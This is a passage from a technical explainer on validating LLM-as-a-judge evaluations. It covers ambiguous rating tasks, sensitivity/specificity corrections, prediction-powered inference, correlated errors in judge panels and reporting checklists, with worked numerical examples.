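People also disagree with one another, so a judge's failure to match a single human grade proves little. Failing to match the average of several raters is stronger evidence, because averaging removes much of the random disagreement. Such disagreement also can't explain the judges' severity. The trained essay raters often disagreed about individual essays, but their averages were almost the same, unlike the judges' averages.

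The objection is stronger when the rubric allows more than one reasonable answer. One careful reader may find a sarcastic reply toxic while another finds it harmless, and adding raters won't produce a single correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when developers force human raters and model judges to choose one label in such cases.

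Suppose a developer wants to block every reply that a reasonable reader could call toxic. Of 100 replies, 20 are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless and 30 are debatable. When people have to answer yes or no to whether each reply is toxic, they give the debatable ones the benefit of the doubt and say no. Judge A gets all the clear cases right and says yes to the debatable ones. Judge B says no to the debatable ones, as people do, but also misses 10 of the 20 clearly toxic replies.

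| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with people's forced answers | 70% | 90% |
| Makes the right blocking decision | 100% | 60% |

The usual validation would select Judge B, although Judge A does exactly what the developer wants. People would also have accepted "yes" for the 30 debatable replies, but their forced answers don't show this. Judge A loses points only because its verdicts on those replies differ from the forced answers.

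Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters instead for a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable. They tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or a reply is toxic. Selecting a judge by the standard measures sometimes led to one that performed as much as 31% worse than the judge selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the largest gap was 34%, in a comparison of five judges of toxic comments. On some tasks, both methods led to the same judge.

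Judges also differed in how they broke ties. For the fluency of summaries, Guerdan and colleagues estimated that a judge that had chosen the negative label would also have accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the judge. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one standard measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have made that estimate worse by 28 percentage points.

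The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody collected response sets from people. The datasets contained only forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled what people would also have accepted and repeated the analysis under a range of assumptions. When few people would have accepted a second label, the best of the standard measures did almost as well as the response sets. It did clearly worse only once 20% to 30% of those who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They also assumed that everyone breaks ties in the same way within a task, which real raters may not do.

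The easiest fix is to remove the ambiguity before grading starts. Adding a "maybe" label, and telling graders to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable, gives the same information as a response set. A clear rule such as "if in doubt, mark the reply as toxic" also gives that information, if it matches the purpose of the score and people and judges receive the same wording.

If human grades already exist, the developer can ask people to regrade a small part of the sample, giving both a single label and every label they consider reasonable. In the simulations, 100 items graded both ways were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete response sets.

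## Correcting an average score for judge errors, and reporting it

Comparing a judge's grades with human grades shows how often the judge makes mistakes. A developer can use those error rates to correct a system's average score without knowing which grades are wrong.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a chatbot's answers, and call an answer good if people would pass it. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The observed pass rate includes good answers that the judge rightly passed and bad ones that it wrongly passed:

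observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the estimate is 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. To check this, suppose 50 of 100 answers are good. The judge passes 45 of the 50 good answers and 15 of the 50 bad ones, or 60 passes in total.

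Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to judges. The error depends on the true rate, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. This judge's scores are too high for systems with a true rate below 75% and too low for systems above it. Improvements also appear smaller than they are. If the true rate rises from 50% to 60%, the observed rate rises only from 60% to 66%.

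### Why the corrected interval is wider

Suppose the 60% comes from 1,000 answers, and the developer measured the error rates on 100 good and 100 bad answers. The usual 95% interval for the raw score is 57% to 63%, which misses the true rate entirely. The corrected estimate has a variance of

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m_b + θ² × a(1 − a)/m_g ] / (a + b − 1)²,

where p is the observed rate on n answers, θ is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity measured on m_g good answers, and b is the specificity measured on m_b bad ones. If the developer knew the error rates exactly, only the first term would remain and the margin would be ±5.1 points. Measuring them on 200 answers increases it to ±10.3. Running the judge on more answers hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would leave ±8.9.

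The correction is also unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad answers at the same rate, so its pass rate contains no information about quality and the formula divides by zero. If they add up to slightly more than 1, small errors in the observed pass rate cause large errors in the estimate. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

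When the observed rate is low, a small error in the estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected rate, even with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. With these values, an observed rate of 5% would be corrected to 2.1%. If the true specificity were 0.95, which is well within the uncertainty of an estimate from 94 dissimilar pairs, the corrected rate would be zero. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals, and listed as a limitation their assumption that the error rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs.

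The correction works when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated the judge in the example above 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. The raw score's 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every rate. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the human result 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

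### When error rates come from another system

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system saves a lot of human grading, but it can make comparisons less accurate. Suppose a second chatbot also gives good answers half the time, but its bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity on them is only 0.50. The judge passes 70% of its answers, and correcting that with the first chatbot's error rates gives 67%. The correction widens the gap between the two equally good chatbots from 10 points to 17.

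*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme real case. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.38 on Qwen's answers but only 1.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided this confidently wrong result, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

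Fiedler recommends comparing the sum of the judge's sensitivity and specificity between systems before using shared error rates to correct their scores. A clear difference is a reason not to share the rates, but sharing them can still distort the comparison when no clear difference is found. On mathematics questions, the sums did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model when the two were almost equal.

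### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It combines many judge scores with a small number of human ones, and it also works for grades such as 1 to 5. The estimate of a mean is

estimate = average judge score on the answers without human grades − average of (judge score − human score) on the answers with them.

Suppose a judge gives 2,000 answers an average grade of 3.8. On another 100 answers, the judge's grades average 3.9 and human grades average 3.5, so the judge grades 0.4 too high and the corrected estimate is 3.4. This is the same subtraction that calibrated the essay judges, but PPI also gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in the 0.4. If the judge's grades and the human grades each have a standard deviation of 1, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% margin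 is ±0.13. The 100 human grades alone would give ±0.20.

A poor judge can make PPI less precise than the human grades alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = average human score + λ × (average judge score without human grades − average judge score with them).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a judge that is poor at telling good answers from bad ones gets little weight.

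The pass/fail example shows how the methods compare. Suppose the 200 human-graded answers are a random sample from the same chatbot, and people passed 100 of them:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 60% | ±3.0 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 50% | ±10.3 points |
| Human grades alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| PPI | 50% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±5.7 points |

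The sensitivity and specificity correction has the widest valid interval because it uses the human grades only to measure the judge's error rates. It does not use the fact that half of the sampled answers were good, which is direct evidence about the chatbot.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the older correction unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, the methods could use 10% of the votes, or 40 to 50 per comparison. For three of the six combinations of judge and comparison, the raw score's 90% interval never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points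 wide. The older correction's intervals always contained it, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide.

Those few human votes alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. This agrees with Lee and colleagues, who found that, with the older correction, none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena could improve on human votes alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85 to make an improvement when the true rate is 50%. GPT-4.1-mini met the formula's condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Developers should therefore always calculate the human-only result too.

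PPI requires the human-graded answers to be representative. Suppose they come from an older set in which 75% of the answers are good. The example judge's two kinds of error cancel at that rate, so PPI would estimate the bias as zero and leave the score at 60%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still return 50% if the judge's error rates were the same on both sets, so it is the better choice when only the share of good answers has changed.

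On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. This may be due to an unlucky split between the human-graded questions and the rest, because PPI++ should be nearly unbiased when the sample is random.

Some scores need an adapted version of PPI. In search evaluation, for example, people grade single documents, but the score is for a whole list of results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends PPI to this case.

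### When a panel of judges helps

Developers without human grades often add more judges and take a vote or an average. This works if the judges make different mistakes. As with repeated runs, shared errors limit the gain. With an average error correlation of ρ, a panel of N judges is worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. *RoPoLL* (2026) concludes from the same formula that the benefit largely runs out after two or three judges, and uses panels of three.

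All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Mistakes in the reference labels could account for some of these errors, but probably not most. About half of the wrong verdicts on those items were "contradiction", a label that applied to only 16.5% of all items, so the judges seem to share a bias towards it.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the errors that judges share, so mixing models from different companies is not a complete remedy. Its ten judges provided only as much information as 3.51 independent judges would. If ten such judges each vote on 100 pairs of answers, a test that treats the 1,000 votes as independent observations understates the variance by a factor of 2.85. It is safer to combine the votes on each pair first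 and count 100 observations.

Panels also rarely beat their best member. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* tested three judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, slightly below the best judge's 0.75. Rao and Callison-Burch found no reliable gain over the most accurate single judge on any of seven sets of graded items, even with stronger models on the panel.

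A panel still helps protect against choosing a poor judge when nobody knows which is best, and its disagreements show which items a person should read. Agreement among its judges is weaker evidence that their scores are right. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with people on material in eight Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap disappeared on the one criterion with a checkable answer.

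### What a report has to contain

To repeat an evaluation, another person needs to use the same judge and process its replies in the same way. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, list 45 questions to answer when reporting an evaluation, including the model's version, the date of access, the settings and how the final score is computed. Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to report at least the score range, the rule for extracting a score, and whether the scores are hard or soft.

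More subtly, a developer can try many prompts and keep the one with the most welcome result. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, compare this to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is statistically significant, and recommend registering the procedure in advance. The questions from Chehbouni and colleagues also cover which models and prompts the developer tested, whether the report includes the results, and what rule the developer used for when to stop testing.

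Interpreting the score requires more than one agreement figure. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers and found that the papers rarely explained how they had handled ties, refusals and invalid replies. They also point out that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are always equal for pass/fail verdicts, so reporting all three provides no more evidence than reporting one.

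Even kappa and correlation together can hide the direction of a judge's errors. Here are two judges on the same 100 answers, half of them good:

| | Good answers failed | Bad answers passed | Accuracy | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 5 | 15 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Strict judge | 15 | 5 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The full table of counts distinguishes them and supplies the sensitivity and specificity for a correction. Zhu recommends reporting both error rates for each line of a checklist, so that a developer can see which lines to rewrite. The intervals should group all verdicts on the same question, because one misunderstanding can affect several of them.

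In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) propose a datasheet for judges, like those for measuring instruments. One test presents two empty or identical answers, where the only right verdict is a tie. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in 67% of these cases, while two larger Qwen models never did. Another test uses answers that contain a known number of required elements, so it is certain which answer is better.

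In these tests, the wording of the tie rule strongly affected the verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B initially picked a winner between equally good answers 26% of the time. It stopped doing so when Usami and colleagues told it to ignore differences in style, but it also recognized an answer with one extra element only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called the rest ties. It still recognized a difference of five elements every time. The tests cover ten artificial tasks and three older models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges, but a reader needs the exact tie instruction to interpret a win rate.

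A complete record can be short. This one uses the chatbot from the start of the section, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Qwen3-32B, exact weights and software version, run on 3 November 2026 |
| Prompt and labels | Full text attached; "pass" or "fail"; four earlier prompts also attached |
| Format | JSON schema with one field, enforced by constrained decoding |
| Decoder | Temperature 0, reasoning off, limit of 20 tokens |
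| Score | Pass = 1, fail = 0; hard labels; every answer counts equally |
| Failed outputs | 7 of 1,000, left out; including them could give 59.6% to 60.3% |
| Repeats | Second run on 200 answers; 3% of verdicts changed |
| Human comparison | 200 random answers from the same chatbot, three raters each; the judge passed 90 of 100 good and 30 of 100 bad answers |
| Result | 60% raw; 50% with PPI++, 95% interval 44% to 56% |

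Fiedler adds that a report should state which kinds of uncertainty its interval covers. This interval covers uncertainty from the choice of answers in both samples, but not from a change of prompt or a new version of the judge, either of which would need a new comparison with people.
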